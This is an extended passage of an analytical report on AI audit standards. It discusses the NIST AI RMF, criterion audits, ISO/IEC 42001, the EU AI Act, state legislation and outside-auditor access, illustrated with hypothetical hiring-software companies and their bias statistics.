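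| Women aged 50 and over | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.63 |

Men's rate is the same in both age groups, so a comparison by age alone would also have understated the gap. Birch hires an outside statistician, who repeats the test and confirms that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The company then traces the gap to a penalty for career breaks and writes a 60-page report on the data, the method and the findings.

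Under MEASURE 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". Alder evaluated bias and documented the result in two lines, so it can claim to meet the subcategory just as Birch can. Birch could sell the software without fixing it and still keep its claim, because MEASURE 2.11 covers the evaluation and not what the company does about the results.

A defender of the framework would answer that its subcategories should be read together, which makes the framework much harder to satisfy with a memo. Alder's memo does not identify its test data or tools, so it falls short of MEASURE 2.1. Nobody outside the development team took part, which is a problem under MEASURE 1.3. Alder also ignored age without recording the omission, although MEASURE 1.1 calls for organisations to document the risks they will not measure. For Birch, MANAGE 1.3 calls for a planned response to any risk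 the company considers a high priority.

This answer works if a company has to meet the whole framework, but NIST does not expect every organisation to do that. It lets users select categories and subcategories according to their resources, and says the actions "do not constitute a checklist". If a statute merely told companies to follow the framework, Alder could argue that it had chosen MEASURE 2.11 and left out MEASURE 2.1. Legislators could prevent this by listing the subcategories every company must meet, but they would then be using the framework in a way that NIST avoided, and a small firm might struggle with a long list.

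Even a mandatory list would not set thresholds, such as a minimum ratio between selection rates. It would not specify what evidence is sufficient, including how many applicants a test must cover and whether an outsider must repeat it. Nor would it define how many failures, or which ones, should cause a system to fail the audit overall. The framework also lacks a rule on publishing assessments, although MANAGE 4.3 calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors.

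NIST left these gaps on purpose, describing the framework as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". Its reasons are sensible, because an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender could be disastrous in a system that reads medical scans. A single limit for every use would be too strict for some and too lax for others. NIST therefore tells organisations to follow the risk tolerances in existing laws and professional rules, and to define "reasonable" ones where no guidelines exist. NIST also suggests in the Playbook that they align their risk management with applicable legal standards.

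The result can be circular, because legislators may name the framework to avoid setting a limit themselves, while the framework refers companies back to whatever limit the law sets. If neither the law nor the framework contains a limit, the company chooses its own. A court could still ask whether that choice was "reasonable", but it would have little to compare it with. The one firm limit NIST sets is that development and deployment should stop if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring or a catastrophic risk. That might settle an extreme case, but it does not help an auditor interpret a ratio of 0.63.

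These gaps limit how much the framework can change a company's incentives. In the earlier calculation, with a $500,000 penalty, the chance of being caught had to exceed 27 percent before a thorough audit became cheaper than a minimal one. If the regulator examines half of all audits, it must be able to prove that more than 54 percent of the minimal audits it examines are inadequate (0.27/0.5). It has almost no chance of doing so if a memo like Alder's meets the standard, and a good chance if the law also requires MEASURE 2.1 and the company has left out its test data. NIST warned that using the framework alone would not provide the appropriate incentives.

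### How profiles could fill the gaps

The best reply to these objections is that the missing details belong in profiles, which are versions of the framework adapted to one sector, use or technology. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of uses that might have their own. It also describes cross-sectoral profiles, which cover things many industries share, such as large language models or cloud services. The framework would then supply a common structure, and each profile would set limits suited to its subject.

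A regulator's profile for hiring software might add the following to the subcategories on bias, assessors and deployment. The numbers are only illustrations.

- The company compares selection rates by sex, ethnicity and age, and by combinations of these with at least 100 applicants.
- An assessor with no financial stake in the company repeats the test every year.
- If any ratio is below 0.8, the company must find the cause and may not deploy the software until it has fixed the problem or justified the gap to the regulator.
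- The regulator receives the full results.

Alder's memo would fail because it left out age and no independent assessor repeated the test. Birch could not quietly sell its software unchanged. The auditor's job would be fairly clear. The profile would need only a page or two because the framework already covers inventories, training, monitoring and the rest.

NIST also describes two profiles that would suit an audit. A Current Profile records how an organisation manages its AI risks now, and a Target Profile records the outcomes it needs to achieve. NIST intended organisations to compare the two when planning improvements, but a regulator could adapt the idea by writing the Target Profile itself and having each company write a Current Profile. The auditor would check whether the Current Profile was true and report where it fell short of the target. This would give the auditor a specific list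 of, say, 30 outcomes to check, which is necessary because the general question of whether a company follows the AI RMF has no clear answer.

NIST's own profiles have not gone this far. In July 2024 the agency released one for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to NIST, the profile helps organisations identify the risks particular to this technology and proposes actions that fit their own goals and priorities. This is useful guidance, but an auditor can't fail a company for having different priorities. It would also be hard to set limits in a profile for a whole technology. The same language model might draft advertisements for one customer and summarise patients' records for another, and a mistake that is trivial in an advertisement could harm a patient.

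NIST has been slow to develop narrower profiles. In April 2026, more than three years after publishing the framework, it released a concept note, an early step towards a profile to guide operators of critical infrastructure. A legislature that adopted the framework today and relied on NIST to supply the thresholds might wait a long time.

Sector regulators may be better placed to write audit standards, since they know the industry and can inspect companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has written a framework for examiners who check how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge, and includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Guidance for examiners is closer to an audit standard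 than guidance for managers is, because it concerns how someone else will judge the work. Few industries that use AI have a regulator with as much access to companies as a bank supervisor has.

NIST describes use-case profiles as reflecting the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of the framework's user, and prescribes no template. So Alder could write its own hiring profile, set limits that its software already meets, and pass. For a profile to serve as a common bar, a regulator, legislature or other body that the company does not control has to write or approve it.

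The profile would set the pass mark, but a shared framework would still save work for a company that sells to both banks and hospitals. The company could use one inventory, one set of responsibilities and one incident-tracking system under both profiles. Regulators could also compare results more easily if they used the same subcategories. The case for the framework is therefore stronger if legislators treat it as the common structure of many standards than if they treat it as a complete standard.

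### Who controls the bar

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so the President's administration can influence what the framework contains. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 tasked the agency with revising the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

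The instruction affects some parts of the 2023 text much more than others. The text does not use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in GOVERN 3, a category on the workforce, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. If NIST removed these provisions, an auditor could no longer cite them when asking whether a team included anyone likely to notice problems the others would miss. The instruction does not mention bias or fairness, so on a narrow reading MEASURE 2.11, which covers both, would survive.

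People can reasonably disagree about whether this is a fault. An elected government directs the agency, so voters can hold it to account more easily than they can a private standards body or an accounting firm. But much of the framework's appeal came from the open process behind it. In 2023 NIST promised regular updates through a consensus-driven process open to all stakeholders, and planned a formal review with the AI community by 2028. The Action Plan settled some of the changes before any such review.

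State legislators who cite the framework can limit their exposure to such changes by naming version 1.0 alone. Companies' duties then stay fixed, but the text will become outdated. If a law instead refers to whichever version is current, a federal revision can change companies' duties in that state without a vote by its legislature. A compromise is to name one version and have a state agency decide whether to adopt each new one.

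Even the framework's name is now unsettled. A federal order in September 2026 renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI. By the end of that month, NIST's main topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, though it still listed the framework under its old name. In November, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) applied the new term to a workshop held in May. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but in federal documents it now also covers the ordinary software that a bank uses to decide on loans. A reader could easily assume that a framework for "super intelligence" applies only to the most advanced systems, and an employer might wrongly conclude that its hiring software was exempt.

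On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and asked for public comment. It called the draft the successor to the AI RMF 1.0, which should help connect the new title to laws that use the old one. The announcement's diagram still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, but under the numbering system NIST adopted in 2023, the first digit changes only for a major revision. Laws and contracts that cite a subcategory by number will therefore need checking against the final text, in case NIST has moved, reworded or removed it. Until that text is published, version 1.0 is the finished version auditors can use. Critics can also use the comment period to ask for changes that would make the framework a better audit standard, such as replacing the "and/or" in MEASURE 1.3 with a requirement for an independent assessor when a system could do serious harm.

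## The case for testable criteria and accredited auditors

The AI RMF does not specify which subcategories apply, what evidence is enough or how good the results have to be, so some researchers and auditors conclude that nobody can properly audit against it. They want AI auditors to work more like financial auditors, who apply fixed criteria, follow rules about evidence and can lose their licences.

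In a financial audit, the company prepares its accounts under detailed rules, such as when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor gathers evidence on whether the accounts follow those rules, and professional standards govern how much evidence is enough. Two competent auditors examining the same books should usually reach the same opinion. AI auditing is far from having comparable rules and standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the risks of the whole system. It concludes that the audits it reviewed look more like evaluations than formal audits.

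AI auditors already have plenty of guidance. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued tools for AI auditing, and the largest group, with 184 entries, was for identifying and managing standards. These entries included statements of principle, self-assessment checklists and documentation templates. Most were very general, and auditors told the researchers that they still had to piece together criteria from several standards. Some wanted regulators to do more to define good practice.

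### How a criterion audit works

Lam and colleagues propose the criterion audit, in which an independent external auditor checks a system against a public list of requirements that come from a law or standard. Each requirement must be something the auditor can observe or verify, and clear enough to settle whether the system meets it. The system must meet all of them.

When Lam and colleagues designed an audit for New York City's law on hiring software, no set of criteria was in wide use, so they derived 14 from the law and their own experience as auditors. Eight concern the statistical test for bias, three concern who is accountable for it, and three concern the company's risk assessment. The law explicitly required only the statistical test, but they added the other six criteria because an auditor can't judge whether a test is reliable without knowing who was responsible for it and which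 risks the company had considered.

The audit itself has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what the company has already tested, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
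4. The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors beforehand.
5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

The company does the testing, and the auditor judges the quality of that work. The report also states the level of assurance, a term from accounting. With "reasonable" assurance, the auditor makes a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the system meets the criteria". With "limited" assurance, the auditor has done less work and says only that nothing came to light to suggest the system falls short. A reader who misses the difference could trust the second statement far too much.

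The table applies some of the New York criteria to the two-line memo in which Alder reported that its software selected women at 0.93 times the rate for men.

| Subject of the criterion | Evidence the auditor needs | What the memo offers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A description of the data set and a reason for using it | Nothing |
| Groups | Results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, with a list of characteristics left out | Sex only |
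| Outcome | A definition of "selected" and a reason for choosing it | No definition |
| Ratios | Each group's ratio, with its margin of error | One ratio, with no margin |
| Accountability | Proof that someone responsible for bias can influence changes to the product | Nothing |
| Risk assessment | An assessment less than a year old that considers several affected groups | Nothing |

The memo fails on every row, and a regulator could simply list what is missing.

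### What the criteria would catch

The New York criteria even specify which statistical test to use. If a sample has at least 30 people, the company must use a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. Birch, the more careful company, found that its software selected 400 of 1,000 men but only 50 of 200 women aged 50 and over. Overall, it selected 450 of these 1,200 people, or 37.5 percent, so the calculation is:

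z = (0.40 − 0.25) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)) = 0.15 / 0.0375 = 4

If the software treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 10,000. For Alder's comparison of all men with all women, z is about 1.4, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. Any auditor with the same data would get the same answers.

However, the criteria don't require Birch's comparison, because the New York law covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age. If Alder honestly did everything in the table and found no gaps by race or sex, it could pass even though its software selected older women at 0.63 times the rate for men. The report would at least disclose that nobody had tested for age, since the company has to list the characteristics it left out. A good auditor might also notice that the risk assessment ignored the software's penalty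 for career breaks and refuse to pass it, but a weaker auditor might not. Lam and colleagues therefore want auditors to have standard training and accreditation as well as a list of criteria.

If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify why the software disadvantages that group, but the criteria set no ratio at which the system fails. An auditor has to decide whether the justification is good enough. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently rigorous" elsewhere in the list leave similar room for judgement.

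### The limits its designers admit

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their method, the criterion audit, can't be much better than the rule behind it. If the rule is too broad, the audit is ineffective, and if it is too restrictive, the auditor may end up following a checklist that misses the law's purpose. They think New York's rule focuses too much on publishing ratios, since it doesn't require employers to use a tool that has passed its audit.

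They also point out that AI auditors have no agreed terms for their conclusions. A financial auditor can give one of four opinions: the accounts are fair, they are fair except for a particular matter, they are not fair, or the auditor can't form an opinion. Investors know what each one means. The EU's Digital Services Act has a simpler scale of "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative", but elsewhere one auditor's pass may mean something quite different from another's.

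Training is another problem, because most auditors learn on the job. Competition for clients also discourages independence. Lam and colleagues say that an auditing firm takes a business risk by adopting stricter independence rules than New York requires.

All six authors worked for BABL AI, a company that had been selling these audits since 2022. Their experience makes the criticisms more credible, but they also had a commercial interest in the spread of audits, as they acknowledge. BABL AI also wrote the criteria for its own audits, which is roughly what a standard is supposed to prevent. Its 14 criteria were stricter than the law, but a less scrupulous firm could write easier ones.

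### What an ISO certificate shows

International standards bodies have already written criteria that no single auditor controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish three standards with easily confused numbers.

| Standard | Subject | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI | A certificate for the organisation |
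| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | How to carry out and document an impact assessment | No certificate, because it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | The competence and procedures of bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | Accreditation for the certifier |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI, consider the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It also writes a statement listing the controls it has adopted and justifying any it has left out. An outside certifier can then check the documents, interview staff and look at a sample of records.

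If Alder obtains a certificate, it shows that when the certifier visited, Alder had a working management system that met the standard within the part of the business named on the certificate. The certifier might have confirmed that Alder has a procedure for testing bias and follows it, but did not have to run the software on any applicants. The certificate therefore doesn't show that the software is accurate, fair or lawful, or that 0.63 is an acceptable ratio. It may not cover the software at all if Alder limited the scope to another product.

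A customer who receives such a certificate should ask for its scope and the statement of controls, and check whether the certifier is accredited. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 gives some confidence that the certifier can judge how a company manages AI. Testing a model for bias is a different skill, which an accredited certifier may lack.

The certificate still has some value. A company is more likely to find bias if someone is responsible for looking for it, and a certifier who returns regularly can notice when procedures lapse. But a buyer may wrongly assume that a certificate for the organisation also covers the product.

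### The European route

The EU's AI Act does regulate the product. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider itself checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Alder could therefore legally do its own assessment in Europe. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need outside checks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the Act does not require independent external audits for all AI systems.

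Some organisations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be affected and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The city would have to do this if its benefits software counted as high-risk, but a private employer that bought Alder's software normally would not.

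The Act is too general to serve as a test. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail in harmonised standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still rebut this "presumption of conformity". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself create the presumption.

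This arrangement gives companies a good reason to follow precise criteria, but such criteria take a long time to write. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lack of standards was a major reason. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but that would still require agreement on the details.

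A legislature that insists on testable criteria therefore has to choose between waiting for them and starting with a vaguer duty. Waiting leaves people unprotected, while a vague duty gives companies time to settle into the minimal habits that Edelman warns about.

### Who would own the criteria

AI changes faster than standards bodies usually work, so some researchers would rather create a permanent institution than write one standard. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that issuing more and more audit standards can do harm, because the standards conflict and companies ignore them. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting, they propose a board that would develop audit methods and keep revising them. They also want auditors to examine both the finished product and how the company develops it.

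Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues have a similar plan for the companies that build the most capable AI models. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards and could revoke poor auditors' accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, since someone who can assess a company's information security may know little about testing a model.

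Each report would also state which of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance the audit reached. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organisation. Nobody can yet audit at Level 3 or 4. The levels would help a reader compare two favourable reports when one auditor inspected the model and the other read a summary.

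Audit findings would also expire. A conclusion may become misleading within days if the company changes the model, so the report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions and lapse when an important assumption no longer held. A three-year certificate would suit a company's governance better than it would suit a model that changes every month.

Lam and colleagues want auditors in a criterion audit to apply a fixed public list of criteria, whereas Brundage and colleagues want a standard process within which auditors can define their own metrics and change the scope as problems emerge. A fixed list suits a hiring tool, where the main harm is familiar and easy to count. It suits a frontier model less well, because the auditor may be looking for a danger that nobody has measured before. But auditors with more freedom can also be more lenient, so Brundage and colleagues' approach depends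 more on the accrediting body.

### California's attempt

California came close to creating a body to write the criteria. SB 813, as it stood in June 2026, would have set up a seven-member commission to publish "minimum compliance standards" for judging whether a system met state law and "advanced safety standards" for judging whether it went well beyond that. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards in health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber also asked whether the standards would be advice or would become binding in practice without the usual safeguards for regulations.

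Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much thinner version of the bill on September 9, 2026, which dropped the commission and the two kinds of standard. The law is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations".

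To qualify, an auditor must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also consider the auditor's staff, independence and management of conflicts of interest. The company being assessed can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending auditors or revoking their status for reasons such as misleading reports and poor documentation.

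The law does more to define a good auditor than a good audit. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency has to consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify suitable ones, but it doesn't have to set a passing threshold. Two approved auditors could therefore test the same hiring software in different ways and disagree about whether a ratio of 0.63 was acceptable. Companies don't have to hire an approved auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

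A companion law, AB 1405, goes further by restricting who may sell audits. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers or conducts an audit of a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and objectivity, and people can report their misconduct to the state. Accountants, who already have a regulator, are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions.

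Business groups opposed AB 1405, arguing in part that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no comprehensive standards. According to the committee's analysis, this gap is probably why several earlier California bills lost their audit requirements. But auditors have little reason to invest in standards and training if no law creates demand for their work, so a legislature that waits for the profession to mature may wait indefinitely.

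In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make large frontier developers commission yearly audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI auditors don't, so the bill would require audits before much of the auditors' work has been defined. In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have a federal centre both license auditors and set standards for their conduct. Large developers would have to engage a licensed auditor twice a year.

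### A bank supervisor that chose not to set criteria

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could have set testable criteria for banks when it issued its framework for examiners in November 2026. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

Much of the framework would be easy to check. For instance, before deploying an AI agent, a bank may document what the agent is for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. The framework also offers a sensible way to decide which systems to examine most closely. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts, because its mistakes would do more harm.

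The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank that has not listed what its agent can do therefore does not violate the framework, although an examiner could still object under the general duty to operate safely and soundly.

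The OCC could easily turn this item into a criterion by requiring banks to list every action an agent can take. Examiners could then pick 20 actions from the agent's logs and check that each was on the list. The regulator chose instead to let examiners adjust to the size of the bank and its use of the technology, and it expects to revise the framework often. That flexibility is less risky with public examiners than with private auditors, because a bank can't dismiss an examiner who asks too much. The flexibility also means other industries can't simply adopt the framework as an audit standard.

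### Would the result just be a longer checklist?

Replacing a vague duty with testable criteria could give companies more requirements to meet without making anyone safer. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) offers the most direct evidence for this worry. It examines ASB 018, a standard for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret samples that may contain DNA from several people. The paper compares the standard with five published audit reports and finds many gaps between what the standard was meant to achieve and the audits it allowed.

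They blame the way the standard was written. It used vague language, left key concepts undefined, and let auditors assess interdependent components separately. For example, an auditor of DNA software might confirm that a laboratory had tested many samples, and separately that it had tested complicated mixtures, without checking whether it had tested enough complicated mixtures. The five reports show that having a formal standard is not enough, though they cover only one kind of software and can't establish how common such failures are.

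Defenders of testable criteria can accept all of this and still argue that the remedy is better criteria. The study itself recommends clearer goals, more specific requirements and a role for people beyond the standard's intended users. It also warns that fitting requirements too closely to what laboratories already do can make a standard easy to adopt but ineffective.

Lam and colleagues try to keep criteria from being checked in isolation by making auditors share what they find. Suppose a company's risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the bias statistics, who can then ask whether the company measured who reaches the first page. If the company counted everyone on the full list as "selected", its ratios could look perfect even though recruiters never saw most of the women.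 An auditor working alone through a checklist could miss this and approve both documents.

This defence relies on judgement, which brings back some of the original difficulty. A criterion that leaves nothing to judgement is easy to enforce, but companies can easily satisfy it without solving the problem behind it. Criteria that call for judgement can catch more, but they also give a company more to gain from finding a lenient auditor. Supporters therefore need both criteria to limit how lenient an auditor can be and accreditation to punish those who abuse the remaining discretion. Even accreditation does not fully solve the problem, since inspectors still find poor work among licensed financial auditors.

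Companies can also learn to pass a test without improving what it is meant to measure. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a company could reverse-engineer their criteria, although they did not consider this an immediate concern. One safeguard is to publish the requirements but keep the test cases secret. Alder would then know that its software had to treat older women fairly, but not which applications the auditor would submit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) accepts that standards are vital for checking compliance but argues that, because they can be gamed, some outside investigators should be free to look beyond them.

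## The case for outside scrutiny and a say for affected people

Testable criteria and accredited auditors make an audit harder to fake, but somebody still has to decide what the auditor looks for. NIST has long tested commercial face recognition software, but it began comparing error rates between demographic groups only in 2019, after outside researchers had published *Gender Shades*. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the agency therefore missed for years that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

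Some researchers conclude that an imbalance of power is a bigger problem for AI auditing than a lack of method. The company or the experts it hires usually define what counts as an "impact", and that definition limits what an assessment can find. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call the definition an ethical choice because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'. A more precise standard written by the same experts may still omit the harms that matter most to benefit claimants or job applicants. These researchers therefore want outsiders to have a right to investigate and affected people to have a say in what counts as harm.

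### How an impact differs from a harm

An environmental assessment of a factory might estimate how much pollution the factory will add to a river, but not how many children will fall ill or how many families will stop swimming there. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss et al., 2021) uses this kind of example to distinguish impacts, which are measures that assessors agree to use, from harms, which are what happens to people. Assessors need such measures because they can't forecast every illness, but a measure can become a poor guide to the harm it represents.

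In the benefits example, the city might measure how often its software flags honest claimants in each group and find equal rates. But if a needless investigation delays payment, and families in one group have savings while families in the other do not, the harm could be very unequal without the city's measure showing it.

Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Myanmar, where in 2018 Facebook had the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assess its effects on human rights. Critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that had forced 650,000 Rohingya refugees to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants followed international guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, they noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. But they never mentioned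 the refugee crisis in their report, and they referred to genocide twice, once when describing action Facebook had taken and once when describing how it could help victims.

The consultants had followed the accepted method, which led them to focus on rights in the abstract rather than on the people who had fled. Together with public pressure, the assessment led Facebook to remove pages and accounts linked to the military, including the commander-in-chief's. But no outside body could reject the report or order further changes.

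Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment makes a company accountable only if it goes to an outside body that can demand changes, which they call a forum. US environmental agencies have this power over private projects, but in many human rights and privacy assessments the organisation judges its own work.

A forum also has to decide whether the list of harms is complete, which leads to a problem the paper calls the "assessor's regress". An assessment is adequate if it finds the possible harms, but the only way to learn what those are is to carry out an assessment. The paper proposes that regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities agree on the list, since each knows something the others don't. This is a reasonable way to find omissions, but agreement does not prove that the list is complete, and the proposal offers little help when the groups disagree.

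### What companies do with an assessment

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) examines what happens when companies must write their own assessments. The assessments should make designers think about harm before it becomes expensive to prevent, and leave a record that regulators and the public can learn from. The law has to rely on the company's own people because they know the system best.

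Selbst, a law professor, builds on Edelman's account of how employers came to define compliance with civil rights law. Companies tend to translate legal duties into questions about profit and liability, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Research on privacy found that companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy because the effect of security on profit was clearer. A team at Alder, the company with the two-line memo on bias, might similarly record the harm to older women as a small risk of a lawsuit. The company would then use the assessment to reduce that risk, perhaps by changing its contracts instead of its software.

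Selbst therefore expects the first goal to succeed only at companies that feel a social obligation. He is more optimistic about the second, because regulators can learn from the record even if some companies contribute little. If 50 makers of hiring software explain their design choices and 20 of the explanations are useless, the other 30 may still show which choices tend to produce bias. The record could also help in court. A rejected applicant who sues needs to know why the company chose its training data and whether it tested a less discriminatory version. The company now has little reason to write this down.

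How much people learn from an impact assessment depends on its questions. One question on Canada's official questionnaire is whether a system will use data from multiple sources. Selbst points out that a yes or no answer reveals little about whether the data will cause discrimination. He would ask the company to describe each source, explain why it chose it and say what effects it expects. Open questions can reveal problems that a regulator did not anticipate, but the answers are harder to mark than compliance with the fixed requirements of a criterion audit.

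To counter evasive answers, Selbst proposes combining open questions with minimum standards in law. The law would specify which harms count and what outcomes are unacceptable, but leave companies free to decide how to do better. Precise minimums are harder to reinterpret, though they may encourage companies to treat the regulator as an opponent and do no more than the law requires. Selbst hopes leading companies will set norms that others copy, but admits this optimism may be unwarranted.

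### A system for outside auditors

Raji and colleagues want the law to support people who investigate companies from outside. Their paper *Outsider Oversight* compares audit systems in fields such as finance, food, medicine and environmental protection, and proposes an audit system for AI with four main parts.

An early version of the EU's Digital Services Act offered outside access only to academic researchers. Raji and colleagues want a broader pool of auditors and would also accredit journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, partly because academics tend to choose questions new enough to publish. They would rather have a regulator, an accrediting body or a central fund choose or pay auditors than leave both to the company being audited.

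The proposal would also give accredited auditors protected access. Every audit system in the comparison gives auditors some access to confidential information, while people who investigate AI often face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements. Professional standards would set out when auditors have legal protection, and an auditor who sold a company's secrets or handled its data carelessly could lose accreditation.

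A national incident system would help regulators decide where to send auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration already collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices, and inspects products that attract repeated complaints. One study of nursing homes compared complaints with the results of later inspections and found that complaints can be informative. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report some kinds of problem, and many people don't know that an algorithm was used to judge them. The system's operators would therefore need to seek out reports from those groups, and organisations would have to disclose which algorithms they use.

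Under Raji's plan, as summarized in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, an independent board would certify auditors, set standards for their work and oversee it. Auditors would file their reports in a register, with summaries available to the public or to approved applicants.

In the benefits example, claimants born abroad might report that the city keeps investigating them without finding anything. The regulator would notice the pattern, and the board could assign the case to an accredited welfare-rights group working with a statistician, even if no one at the city suspected a problem. The city would have to give them the data they needed and could not keep the result secret.

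Most of the evidence for this design comes from other industries, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is incomplete. They also note that the parts may depend on each other. For example, access may achieve little if the auditor is not independent.

### How much access an auditor needs

Black-box access means being able to test a system only through its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from three deeper kinds of access. The last column applies them to Alder's hiring software, which penalises career breaks.

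| Access | What the auditor can do | What this could add at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs | Compare applications that differ only in a career break |
| Grey-box | See limited internal information, such as probabilities | See how close each rejected applicant came to selection |
| White-box | Inspect the whole model and retrain it | Trace which features lower an applicant's score |
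| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Find out where the penalty came from and whether staff knew about it |

Black-box testing has several weaknesses. A system can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who never thinks of career breaks won't submit the pair of applications that would reveal how the system treats them. Auditors also can't examine components separately. A chatbot might seem safe only because a filter blocks its worst answers, and the filter may be easy to remove. Finally, a company that knows the test cases can tune its system to pass them.

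With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures more efficiently. They can also train it further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Outside-the-box access is often more useful for auditing a hiring tool, since the training data may explain any bias. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, so that readers can judge how far to trust a favourable result.

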